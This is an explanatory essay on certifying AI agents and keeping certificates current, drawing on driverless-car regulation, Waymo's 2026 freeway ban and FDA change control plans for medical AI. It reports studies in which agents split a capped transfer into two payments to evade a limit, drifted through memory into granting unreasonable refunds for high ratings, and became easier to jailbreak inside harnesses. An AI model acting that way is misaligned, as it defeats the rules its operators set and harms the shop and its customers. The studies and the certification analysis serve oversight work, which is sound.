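# Certifying AI agents and verifying their properties over time

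## What it means to certify an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and move money. A certificate for an agent is a statement by a named body that the agent has stated properties, within a stated scope and for a stated period. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) traces certification from the craft guilds of twelfth-century Europe, where membership vouched for a craftsman's skill, to the machines that later took over part of the craftsman's work. An agent fits neither category well, because it exercises judgement somewhat as a skilled worker does, but its owner can quickly make many copies of it, give it new tools or replace its underlying model.

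An agent that handles refunds for an online shop reads a customer's message, looks up the order, compares the request with the shop's returns policy, and either pays the money back or declines. Researchers often test agents in a simulated shop like this, called τ-bench. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, the simulation has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, 7 of which can change records. Most of what anyone would want certified concerns the tools that can change records.

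The customer wants the refund that the law and the contract promise. Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that this covers statutory rights when goods are faulty or buyers change their minds, plus anything the shop's own terms add, such as a longer returns period. The CMA also expects someone with appropriate experience to review the agent's exchanges regularly, and it holds the shop responsible even if another company supplied the agent. The regulator therefore needs assurance about the shop as well as the software. A bank or card network has narrower concerns. According to Visa's *From bot to buyer*, which describes a protocol for agents that shop for consumers, these include whether the agent has authority to act, where it comes from and whom it represents. A refund agent sends money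 from the shop to the customer, so a bank would presumably also want limits on amounts and destination accounts.

### Model, agent and agent instance

A certificate could cover a model, an agent or an agent instance. The model is the trained network that generates text and chooses the next action. The agent is that model plus the software around it, called the harness, which consists of the standing instructions, tools, memory and the loop that feeds results back to the model. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety, treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools, memory and history. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare an instance to a process on a computer, since one program can run as many processes at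 once.

Safety results for a model do not carry over reliably to an agent built on it. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first alone and then inside five scientific harnesses. A request succeeded if any of three tries produced a harmful answer. When the requests were worded plainly, 2% succeeded against GPT-5.2 alone. In three of the harnesses, 20%, 24% and 72% succeeded, while in the other two the rate barely changed. The newest model they tested, GPT-6-Luna, showed no such rise under plain requests, but an attack that adapted to its replies succeeded 2% of the time against the model alone and 8% to 30% of the time against the agents. Lee and colleagues do not know which parts of a harness cause the change, so a certifier cannot estimate an agent's safety by applying a standard adjustment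 to the model's score.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) describe an experiment closer to the refund desk in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two models a rule against transferring more than $1,000 and against splitting a payment to get around the limit. A model asked to move $2,000 refused when it had no tools, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had a transfer tool and the same rule. The models are old and open-weight, so the rates in the study are weak evidence about current products, but the design isolates the effect of the tool because nothing else changed.

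Inferring an instance's behaviour from tests of the agent is just as uncertain, because memory can change the instance after testing. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) reports a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, in which an agent stored its experiences and received ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady, then worsened sharply at round 60. The logs showed that shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and come to associate refunds with good ratings. This experiment was small, but in a broader set of 40 constructed cases, leading models of 2025 often harmed the customer or the business by repeating whatever had earned praise before. None behaved unsafely once the researchers removed the memory.

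If each customer conversation counts as a separate instance of an agent, a busy shop may create thousands a day, more than any certifier could test. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards, finds that standards bodies mostly treat agents as short-lived, replaceable workloads acting for a person or an organisation. The practical approach is probably to certify an agent in a fixed configuration and then check that each instance matches it. The certificate's operating envelope is the set of uses, tools, permissions and conditions it covers. A shop can keep an agent inside that envelope much more easily if it wipes the agent's memory between customers than if it lets the memory grow.

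### Making, verifying and revoking claims

Chan and colleagues describe certification as a set of tools for making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent. A user, the company that deploys the agent or an outside auditor can make the claim. Their examples include which tools the agent can reach, how capable it is after any modification, how much autonomy it is allowed, and whether it deletes sensitive information after use. Verification requires checking both that the claim is true and that the certificate belongs to the agent presenting it, since a fraudster could attach an honest agent's certificate to a different one. Chan and colleagues mostly raise questions about revocation. They note that claims about future behaviour may become outdated the longer an agent operates, but they set no rule for when to withdraw them.

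Certificates work alongside identity binding and agent IDs. Identity binding authenticates a person or company and links that identity to the agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private until someone has a legitimate reason to ask for it. An agent ID uniquely identifies an instance of an agent and can also carry the instance's certificates and the identity bound to it. For the refund agent, the ID would identify one conversation, the certificate would show the customer's bank what a certifier had established about the agent, and identity binding would link the agent to the shop responsible for any mistake.

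In an earlier proposal, *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) list what a stranger must know before relying on such an ID: that nobody altered it in transit, that its claimed issuer really issued it, that it belongs to this instance, and that the issuer deserves trust. Cryptographic signatures can help with tampering and forgery, but whether the issuer deserves trust is a question about institutions.

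Chan, Wei and colleagues hope that certificates would give developers a reason to build certain safeguards into agents, if counterparties prefer agents that have them. Certificates might also support claims for redress, such as reversing a payment after an auditor confirms that an attacker had slipped instructions into the agent's input.

They say that some properties may be impossible to verify with present science, such as a useful bound on whether an agent will ever break a safety constraint. A certificate for such a property would offer false security. Other properties can be checked in principle, but only by intrusive means, such as reading an agent's logs to find out whether it ever dealt with a particular other agent. Certifiers can also be incompetent or captured, or fail to do the work. Their example is TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy practices and often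 carried out no checks. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because a seal was most useful to the sites with the most to hide. They suggest oversight of certifiers and openness about how certifiers work, which are sensible remedies but leave open who would do the overseeing.

### Three kinds of property

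How hard it is to certify an agent depends largely on which property the certificate covers. Facts about configuration are the easiest to establish, such as which model version is running, which tools the agent can call, how large a refund it can issue, and whether a person must approve the refund. An auditor can read these from settings and access records, and a signed record from the computer running the agent can show that those settings are still in force. Permissions need precise wording. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic study of agents that act through their users' accounts, argues for certifying each task separately, so that permission to compare products doesn't also let an agent pay for them.

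Behavioural tendencies are harder to certify. They include how often the agent refuses a valid claim, how often it pays an invalid one, and how well it resists a customer who lies or tries to manipulate it. No setting records these tendencies, so an auditor can only estimate them from many trials under conditions like those of actual use. The auditor must also decide what counts as failure. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, scores the process separately from the outcome, because an agent can reach the right result and still break policy, for example by processing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. Skill at the task also does not show that an agent is safe. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, two models in the same harness both passed 97.2% of the competence tasks, but the success rates of attacks on them differed by 39.3 percentage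 points. This is a problem for proposals such as *AgentDID* (2026), whose sample credential records an agent's scores for planning and tool use. Those scores may be accurate and still be of little use to a bank judging the risk of a bad payment.

The same promise can be of either kind. "This agent never refunds more than £200" is a fact of configuration if the payment system rejects larger sums, and a behavioural tendency if the only barrier is an instruction to the model. A certifier should always ask which it is, and prefer the enforced version where one exists. Even an enforced limit needs careful wording, because a limit of £200 per payment still lets the agent refund more than £200 in two payments.

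The remaining kind of fact is about the responsible organisation: who answers complaints, who reviews the agent's decisions, how long the shop keeps its logs, and whether it can pay for mistakes. *Delegation Rights* proposes that the agent's provider accept responsibility for actions outside the authorised scope and for missing logs. The evidence for these facts comes from contracts, insurance policies, staff interviews and the record of past complaints. Organisations change more slowly than software, so this evidence tends to stay current for longer. But paperwork is easy to produce for show, and TRUSTe's failure was over claims of roughly this kind.

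### How a certificate goes out of date

A recertification trigger is a change or event after which someone must review the certificate. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe how triggers might work for one property, the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will act. Their scale runs from agents whose user directs all the work to agents whose user can only watch and press an off-switch. Under their proposal, the developer gives an outside body a working agent and a written case, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The body then runs its own private tests. The certificate holds for one technical specification in one environment. Giving the agent a new tool that can alter a database may invalidate the certificate and require the developer to repeat the procedure, because the agent now meets situations in which it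 might or might not ask for approval.

Feng and colleagues would allow a quicker review for minor updates. This is reasonable, and any affordable scheme will need something like it, but someone has to judge which updates are minor. The chemistry results are a reason for caution, and Lee and colleagues themselves recommend new safety tests whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the software that coordinates them changes.

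A certification scheme can require developers to report a new model version or tool because someone decides to introduce it on a particular date, but memory accumulates without any such decision or date. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) seeded agents' memories with misleading records of past work and then had simulated users reward shortcuts. On tasks with tools, one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, went wrong in 73.5% of cases in the first round and 94.0% by the third. Safety instructions and a tool for correcting the memory reduced the third-round figure only to 85.5%. Because the memories were deliberately misleading, these rates should not be expected in ordinary use. They still show that an agent whose memory drifts needs repeated checks on the individual instance, or a limit on what it may remember, because no single event will trigger a review.

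The environment can also change while the agent stays the same. If the shop extends its returns period, Parliament amends consumer law, or fraudsters find a new trick, an agent that made correct decisions in March can make wrong ones in June, so a certificate needs an expiry date as well as a list of triggers.

It is less clear what should happen in the meantime. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a speculative paper on economies of agents, points out that no formal protocol covers the whole life of an agent's certificate, including emergency revocation and the grace period afterwards. Without one, if a certifier suspends the refund agent on a Friday evening, the shop may not know whether the agent must stop at once, finish the claims already open, or pass everything to staff.

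### Who does what

The terms for these roles come from product certification, and the international reference for them is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to see how far something meets specified requirements. An audit may lead to a certificate or only to a report. If the shop audits its own agent and states that the agent meets the requirements, that statement is a declaration. A bank that examines the agent before connecting it to the bank's systems has an interest as a user, so its review is a second-party assessment. A statement counts as certification only if the body that issues it is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the agent. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is itself competent, impartial and consistent.

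For the refund agent, the chain would begin with a standard-setter, which writes down what a sound refund agent must do. An auditor collects evidence against that standard. A certifier reviews the evidence, decides whether to certify the agent, and can later suspend or withdraw the certificate. An accreditor oversees the certifier. Somebody must also keep a registry of current certificates, because revoking one has no effect if the bank doesn't know about it. The regulator, which is outside the chain, enforces the law and decides how much weight to give the others' work.

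One organisation can hold several of these roles. ISO/IEC allows a certifier to own the scheme under which it certifies, which is convenient but removes a check. The standard-setter's role may be the hardest to fill. Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that most existing standards contained little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty. They also describe certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, in which the certifier determines whether a system meets the written rules, even if those rules are poor.

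### Three legal positions

A certificate can be a voluntary signal, evidence in a legal dispute, or a condition of operating. As a signal, it works like a quality mark. The shop gets one because customers or banks prefer it, and if it is revoked, the shop loses the mark and perhaps some business. ISO/IEC says explicitly that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

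In a dispute, the certificate may help show that the shop took care. The CMA warns businesses that they may break the law if they fail to take appropriate steps to train an agent, or fail to check that their supplier has done so, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. A certificate from a competent body would be some evidence of such a check. The shop would still be responsible, however, and the certificate would be weak evidence if the shop had since added a tool or let the agent work outside its envelope. The other side could also use the certificate, because its stated scope shows what the shop knew was untested.

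When a certificate is a condition of operating, an agent may not run without it. Legislatures can impose this condition, and private companies can impose it within their own networks. VentureBeat reported in *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* that shopping agents must pass Visa's vetting before they receive the signing key that identifies them to merchants as approved. The 2024 proposal for AI IDs suggests a softer condition, in which payment services could admit agents without an ID but limit how fast they transact. The stricter the condition, the more harm a wrong decision does in either direction. A certifier that revokes too readily shuts down a working refund desk, and one that hesitates leaves a faulty agent wrongly paying or refusing refunds while still certified.

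## How driverless cars are approved, monitored and restricted

A driverless taxi is an AI agent whose tools are steering, throttle and brakes. It operates under an official permission that a regulator can narrow. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways but let it keep driving in cities. Driverless cars therefore offer a record of permissions that authorities have granted, then cut back after events tested them. Most proposals for certifying software agents lack such a record.

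### Permission for a use in a context

Conventional certification approves a product after it passes a fixed set of tests late in its development. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, argue that this works poorly for driverless cars and drones, because nobody can list in advance every situation they will meet in public places, and because a machine that learns may change after the test. They propose dynamic certification, in which the certifier approves each use in a specific context. The same drone would need separate approvals to deliver parcels in a suburb and in a city centre. The certifier adds, removes or redefines these approvals as evidence comes in.

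Bakirtzis and colleagues cite drug regulation as a precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration first allows a drug for limited uses under careful oversight, then allows wider use as studies and monitoring support it. Bakirtzis and colleagues concede that these procedures would not transfer directly to software, but use the example to show that staged permission can work.

The process starts with a description of the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, the behaviour that counts as success in each context, and the variations in the environment that it should withstand. All of these can be revised. After a bad result, the certifier may remove a context or the developer may add a module. Bakirtzis and colleagues therefore want certification to begin while the design is still easy to change, whereas regulators often treat the design as fixed and decide only where the product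 may operate.

Testing has three stages. In early-phase testing, developers work in a laboratory or on a computer model to check that the modules do their jobs and to explore contexts the machine has not yet encountered. Transitional testing uses realistic simulators or real surroundings under tight control, such as an industrial park with little public traffic. Testers seek out hard situations to find the limits of good performance. In confirmatory testing, the machine goes into real use, limited only by its permitted pairs, while supervisors watch how reliably it performs and whether its designers' definition of success matches what users want. Supervision relaxes as evidence accumulates, but a surprise in real use may send the machine back to the laboratory.

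### A drone that must land when it loses its signal

Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate the method with a delivery drone that may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it must land where it is and stay down until the connection returns. A delivery robot also moves about on the ground. The drone's designer may have no control over the robot, so the model treats its movements as random. The hazard is that the grounded drone and the robot end up in the same place. Forced landings are rare in a suburb, where the signal is strong, but more frequent for an identical drone in a city, where concrete and steel weaken the signal.

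To calculate the risk, they use a Markov decision process, a model in which a system's next state depends on its current state, the chosen action and chance. Each state records where the drone is, where the robot is and whether the connection is working. An action moves the drone across a grid whose squares represent road junctions, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The process is *parametric* because some probabilities are left as symbols. The drone loses its connection with probability p₁ and, once on the ground, regains it with probability p₂. A program called a model checker finds the policy with the best chance of delivering the parcel without a crash, and calculates that chance for any values of p₁ and p₂.

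A much smaller model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how the calculation works. Suppose the drone must cross five squares that the robot also visits. Over each square it loses its connection with probability p₁ and lands. In every time step on the ground, the robot arrives with probability r = 0.05. If the robot does not arrive, the connection returns with probability p₂ and the drone flies on to the next square. The chance that the robot arrives before the connection returns is

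h = r / (r + (1 − r) × p₂)

and the chance of at least one hazardous landing on the trip is

1 − (1 − p₁ × h)⁵

In a suburb where p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.5, h is about 0.10 and the risk for the whole trip is about 0.9%. In a city where both probabilities are 0.2, h is about 0.21 and the risk is about 19%. If the drone can also take a detour that crosses only two of the robot's squares, the best policy takes it, because it cuts the city risk to about 8%. The certifier can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. If that risk is 2% and p₂ stays at 0.2, the detour is acceptable only where p₁ is below about 0.05. The certificate can then permit flights wherever the measured rate of signal loss stays under that limit.

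In Bakirtzis and colleagues' larger model, the designer first assumes that p₁ and p₂, the probabilities of losing and regaining the connection, are equal. The drone then succeeds at least about 93% of the time, whatever the shared value. This assumption is generous, because a drone in a poor signal area should lose its connection often and regain it slowly, whereas equal probabilities mean that frequent losses come with quick recoveries. If later tests show that the two differ, the designer recalculates with the model. This might lead to a rule that the drone may fly only where p₁ is at most 0.15. The existing design might meet that limit in suburbs, but in cities the developer might have to fit a better radio or arrange for more signal towers.

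City buildings can also help. If the drone can land on roofs, out of the robot's reach, some policy succeeds whatever the values of p₁ and p₂. But the drone may then wait on a roof for a very long time, and the original model leaves out battery charge. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest adding it as another parameter. They also pair the model with continued testing, because any guarantee may rest on wrong assumptions. The method gives a certifier a measurable condition, such as a rate of signal loss, in place of a loose word like "urban".

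### Who grants permission to a driverless car

Regulators of driverless cars already use a version of the (use, context) pair, called the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions in which a car's maker designed it to drive itself, such as certain areas, road types, speeds and weather. It corresponds to a software agent's operating envelope.

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The November restriction on Waymo's freeway driving applied to both its deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). If it had covered only deployment, Waymo could have kept testing empty cars on the freeways. Federally, American carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic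 Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles defects afterwards through recalls. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule specific to automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so state permits provide much of the advance approval.

The European Union, Japan and South Korea use type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) summarises two texts on automated driving that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries with type approval and binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 has the same technical foundation but is a template for a different group of countries, including the United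 States, China and Canada, and has legal force in each only once that country writes it into its own rules. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), a country that finds it cannot do so must give the World Forum its reasons in writing.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen to wait. A 2022 EU regulation already allows Germany's motor transport authority (KBA) to approve driverless vehicles produced in small series, according to KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*.

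Countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a carmaker needs only one. This avoids much duplicated work, but it makes every country depend on the competence of whichever authority the carmaker approached. At a January 2026 meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Switzerland's representative asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of authorities applied to those that merely receive an approval from abroad. The British representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting it. A scheme of mutually recognised certificates for software agents would also depend on the competence of its certifiers, and would need some way to check them.

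### What the maker has to show

The UN texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group. The representative's remarks to the World Forum appear in the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. The general standard is that an automated system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

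Draft guidance leaves the maker to explain what that driver would do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a maker may compare its system with data on a population of real drivers or with the behaviour expected of a good driver, or combine approaches, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better. This flexibility is sensible because cars and countries differ so much. But it also lets the maker choose the benchmark, so the result depends on whether the authority has the expertise to challenge that choice.

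A safety case is a structured document in which the maker sets out claims about the system, arguments for those claims, and supporting evidence. To take an invented example, the maker might claim that the car will not enter a road closed for construction. It might argue that the car's sensors recognise cones, barriers and closure signs, that its map receives notice of planned works, and that the car stops safely when these sources conflict. The evidence would come from simulations, trials on a closed track and drives on public roads. An authority reviewing the case looks for gaps, such as closures that workers mark in an unusual way. Inside Global Tech expects regulators to audit the maker's list of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, which would include a closed freeway ramp.

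Authorities also examine the maker's safety management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control risk throughout the vehicle's life. Sandhu and colleagues point out that these duties extend to suppliers and software developers. In Germany, the maker needs a certificate for this system before the KBA will approve the vehicle. This makes sense because a company that investigates failures properly should catch problems that no examiner thought to test for.

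But an auditor can examine a management system thoroughly and still learn mostly about its paperwork. Some of the proposed changes to the UN guidance would make this more likely. One would delete a sentence about "effective communication channels" and refer only to the existence of such channels. Another would replace the expectation that staff competence be actively developed with a check that the maker has training plans and maintains them. The existence of a plan is easier to verify, and authorities in different countries are more likely to agree about it, but TRUSTe's privacy seals showed the risk of a certifier settling for the easier check.

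Makers' duties continue after their cars are approved and in service. Under the framework that Sandhu and colleagues describe, cars must carry a device that stores data about automated driving. Makers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the operational design domain. Reports of driving outside the domain are especially useful because they can alert the authority to a failure before anyone is hurt, but what counts as outside depends on how the maker wrote the domain. Entering a closed work zone is reportable if the maker excluded such zones, but might not be if the maker wrote only "freeways".

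Recertification triggers are meant to deal with software updates, which let a maker change how thousands of approved cars drive overnight. UN Regulation 156, which the EU has added to its own type-approval requirements according to EUR-Lex, covers both the updates and the maker's system for managing them. The maker must work out whether an update affects anything the approval covers and, if it does, go back to the authority. The new framework also assumes that a car will not learn on the road in ways that change its driving in real time. Bakirtzis and colleagues hoped to certify machines that go on learning, but the UN drafters avoided that difficulty by requiring, in effect, that driving behaviour stay fixed between updates. Regulators of medical software have gone further in one respect by letting makers get certain changes approved in advance.

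Finally, the maker must be able to disable the automated system remotely and keep it disabled until someone restores the authorisation. Otherwise, cars could keep running on software already installed, even after an order to stop.

### Waymo's freeway permission in 2026

Waymo's cars had trouble with roadworks well before the November order. On 18 May 2026 they drove into active construction zones, and restrictions and corrective actions followed, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. By mid-June, Waymo cars had entered highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026), which cites the company and federal filings. In some cases the cars drove past ramp closure signs, CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*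 reports.

Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled its cars to change their software (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*, and included nearly all of Waymo's American fleet. Unlike a defect in a batch of brakes, a software defect affects every car running the same version.

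By November the cars were back on freeways, and three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On Interstate 280, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV concluded that the company's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety", saying its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

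The DMV's order is close to what Bakirtzis and colleagues had in mind. It withdrew permission for freeways but not for city streets. It also put the burden of proof on the permit holder, since the restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Chan and colleagues left open the rule for revocation, and California's approach suggests a workable one, which is to suspend permission in a context if the same kind of failure happens there again after the holder has claimed to fix it.

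The DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways, although the failures had occurred at closures and at a police traffic break, which together make up a tiny part of freeway driving. In theory, it could have banned them only from construction zones, but a car that fails to recognise a closed road cannot reliably avoid closed roads. Freeways are on the map, so the car can avoid them and an inspector can check afterwards that it did. A restriction has to use a boundary that the car can detect even when its faulty part is failing, so it will often cover more driving than the fault affects.

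The June recall shows how difficult it is to restore a permission. Under dynamic certification, the earlier failures would have sent the cars back to transitional testing, where testers would stage many kinds of closures before freeway rides resumed. Paoletto reports that Waymo uses closed courses and phased trials on public roads when it expands its service. Since the cars entered another closure within five months of the recall, either those checks did not cover enough kinds of closures or the new software did not fully fix the cause. Before lifting a suspension, a certifier should want evidence from the context that caused it, including closures that the developer did not choose.

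*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It was the company's second halt of the year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The pause was prudent, but California's order had no force in other states, so pausing there was Waymo's own decision. The DMV announced its order on 17 November, six days after it took effect. A public register with immediate notice would have let other states judge the matter sooner.

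### A good average and a bad context

A robotaxi company facing such an order could point to its overall safety record by comparing its cars' rate of injury crashes per mile with that of human drivers. The result depends on how well the human figure matches the places, roads and times of day in which the robotaxis drive, because trips are not randomly assigned to robotaxis and human drivers. A company that makes the comparison itself also has an interest in the result.

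Even a sound comparison would not resolve the DMV's complaint, because an average weights each context by how much driving happens there, and cars spend very little time at construction closures. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, one of them at a freeway closure, and that robotaxis had 200 over the same distance, ten of them at closures. The robotaxis would have had 80% fewer injury crashes overall but ten times as many at closures.

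An average injury-crash rate would be even less informative in this case, because Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 incidents. A car that drives through a work zone and happens to miss everyone adds miles but no crashes to the record, which slightly lowers the rate. A long-term record also combines many versions of the software, whereas the DMV had to decide about the version on the road in November.

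Waymo could fairly reply that some people who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway will now go with a human driver, so if robotaxis are much safer on freeways overall, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Testing that argument would require crash rates for freeways alone, preferably with near misses at closures included. Passengers also gain most of the benefit of a safer average, while construction workers, who never chose to ride in the car, bear the danger of it being in the wrong lane. On the evidence that was public in November, the DMV's decision seems reasonable, because the repeated incursions were a good reason to suspend the freeway permission, even if a good average would be a reason to leave the city permission in place.

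### What carries over to software agents

The most useful lesson for software agents is that a certifier can narrow a permission without revoking it. Suppose the online shop's refund agent starts accepting forged photographs of damaged goods. The certifier could suspend refunds without a return, but let the agent continue to look up orders and handle returned goods. This would spare the shop most of the disruption of a sudden full suspension. As with freeways, the restriction must not depend on the faulty judgement. The payment system could withhold each refund until the warehouse has scanned the parcel, which would not require the agent to recognise dishonest customers.

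Reporting duties would also apply to AI agents. An agent that tries to call a forbidden tool is roughly like a car outside its operational design domain, and the attempt should be reported even if the system blocked it. The counterpart to the ban on learning in the vehicle would be a rule that an agent may not carry memories from one customer to the next unless someone has reviewed them. Such a rule would probably have prevented the drift in Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation, but it would make personal assistants and other agents whose value lies largely in what they remember less useful.

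A remote stop may be harder to arrange for software than for cars. Waymo operates its own fleet, and its cars cannot copy themselves. A developer that hosts an agent on its own servers can stop every instance, but if a customer downloads the agent and runs it privately, the certifier may not know how many instances exist.

The greatest difference between cars and AI agents is that a car has a bounded physical domain. Freeways are fixed and can be mapped, and a vehicle can move in only so many ways. The boundaries are not always clear, though. In May 2026 the UN's experts considered whether to include animals in the definition of "other road user", and some questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects. A refund agent's tools may be few enough to list, as in the simulated shop with its 15 tools, but customers can write anything to it. Some will study its replies to find wording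 that gets them money, whereas road hazards are not deliberately chosen to exploit a car's weaknesses. If the agent also has a web browser or can write and run its own programs, it is hard to predict what it might do even from a list of its tools.

Software agents also have no obvious equivalent of the mile. Suppose a refund agent makes ten wrong payments in 10,000 conversations, an error rate of 0.1%. If all ten were among the 200 conversations that involved claims above £100, its error rate on large claims is 5%. Both figures are accurate, and a developer would prefer to publish the first. Miles are a crude measure of a car's exposure to risk, but companies can count them in the same way and compare their results with decades of human driving. Few shops have comparable records of how often their staff wrongly paid or refused a refund.

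An AI agent's failures are also harder to count than a car's. A serious crash leaves damage, and usually a police report or an insurance claim. When an agent refuses a customer's valid claim, the customer may give up, leaving only a closed case in the shop's records. To estimate the rate of wrongful refusals, an auditor would have to take a random sample of closed cases and decide each one again from the evidence. This is feasible for a refund desk, where the policy is written down and the orders are on file. It is much less feasible for a general-purpose agent that both books travel and edits contracts, because its tasks have no common standard of success and no natural unit for counting.

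## How medical AI may change after approval

A carmaker in the EU must return to the authority whenever a software update affects something its approval covers. In the US, a maker of medical software can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make later and the tests each must pass, and the maker can then release those changes without applying again. A change plan moves most of the certifier's work to the start, whereas under dynamic certification the certifier would decide on each new use as evidence came in.

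### What a change plan contains

Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C removes that requirement for changes consistent with a plan the FDA has already accepted. It also lets the agency set performance requirements for the changes and require notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

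FDA's current advice on writing a plan is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the August 2025 version of guidance first finalised in December 2024. It covers all three main routes to the American market: premarket approval for the riskiest devices, 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale, and De Novo classification for new kinds of device with lower risks (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

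Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan. The first describes the planned modifications, such as retraining a program on images from more hospitals. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each modification, including the results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications and explains how the tests control those risks.

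A plan covers only the changes it describes, and only if they pass its tests. It cannot give a device a new intended use. A maker that wants to turn a program for detecting eye disease into one for predicting strokes has to submit a new application, however well the program performs. Changing the plan itself, for example by lowering the pass mark for a test, generally requires another review. The EU AI Act similarly does not require a new assessment for changes that a provider settled at the first one.

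### Retraining a program that reads eye photographs

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and its plan allows retraining on new photographs from the same types of camera. Each retrained version must then pass a test on 1,000 patients with the disease and 1,000 without, none of whom appear in the training data. The test measures sensitivity, which is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity, which is the share of patients without it whom the program clears.

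The plan sets a minimum sensitivity of 87% and a minimum specificity of 85%. Since a version might do well on 1,000 patients by luck, the company must compare the minimum with the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly

p − 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of patients. The company produces four new versions.

| Version | Sensitivity (lower limit) | Specificity (lower limit) | Result |
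|---|---|---|---|
| A, retrained on new photographs | 91.5% (89.8%) | 89% (87.1%) | May ship |
| B, retrained on new photographs | 88.5% (86.5%) | 91% (89.2%) | May not ship |
| C, retrained to flag more patients | 95% (93.6%) | 78% (75.4%) | May not ship |
| D, retrained and also detects glaucoma | 93% (91.4%) | 90% (88.1%) | Needs a new application |

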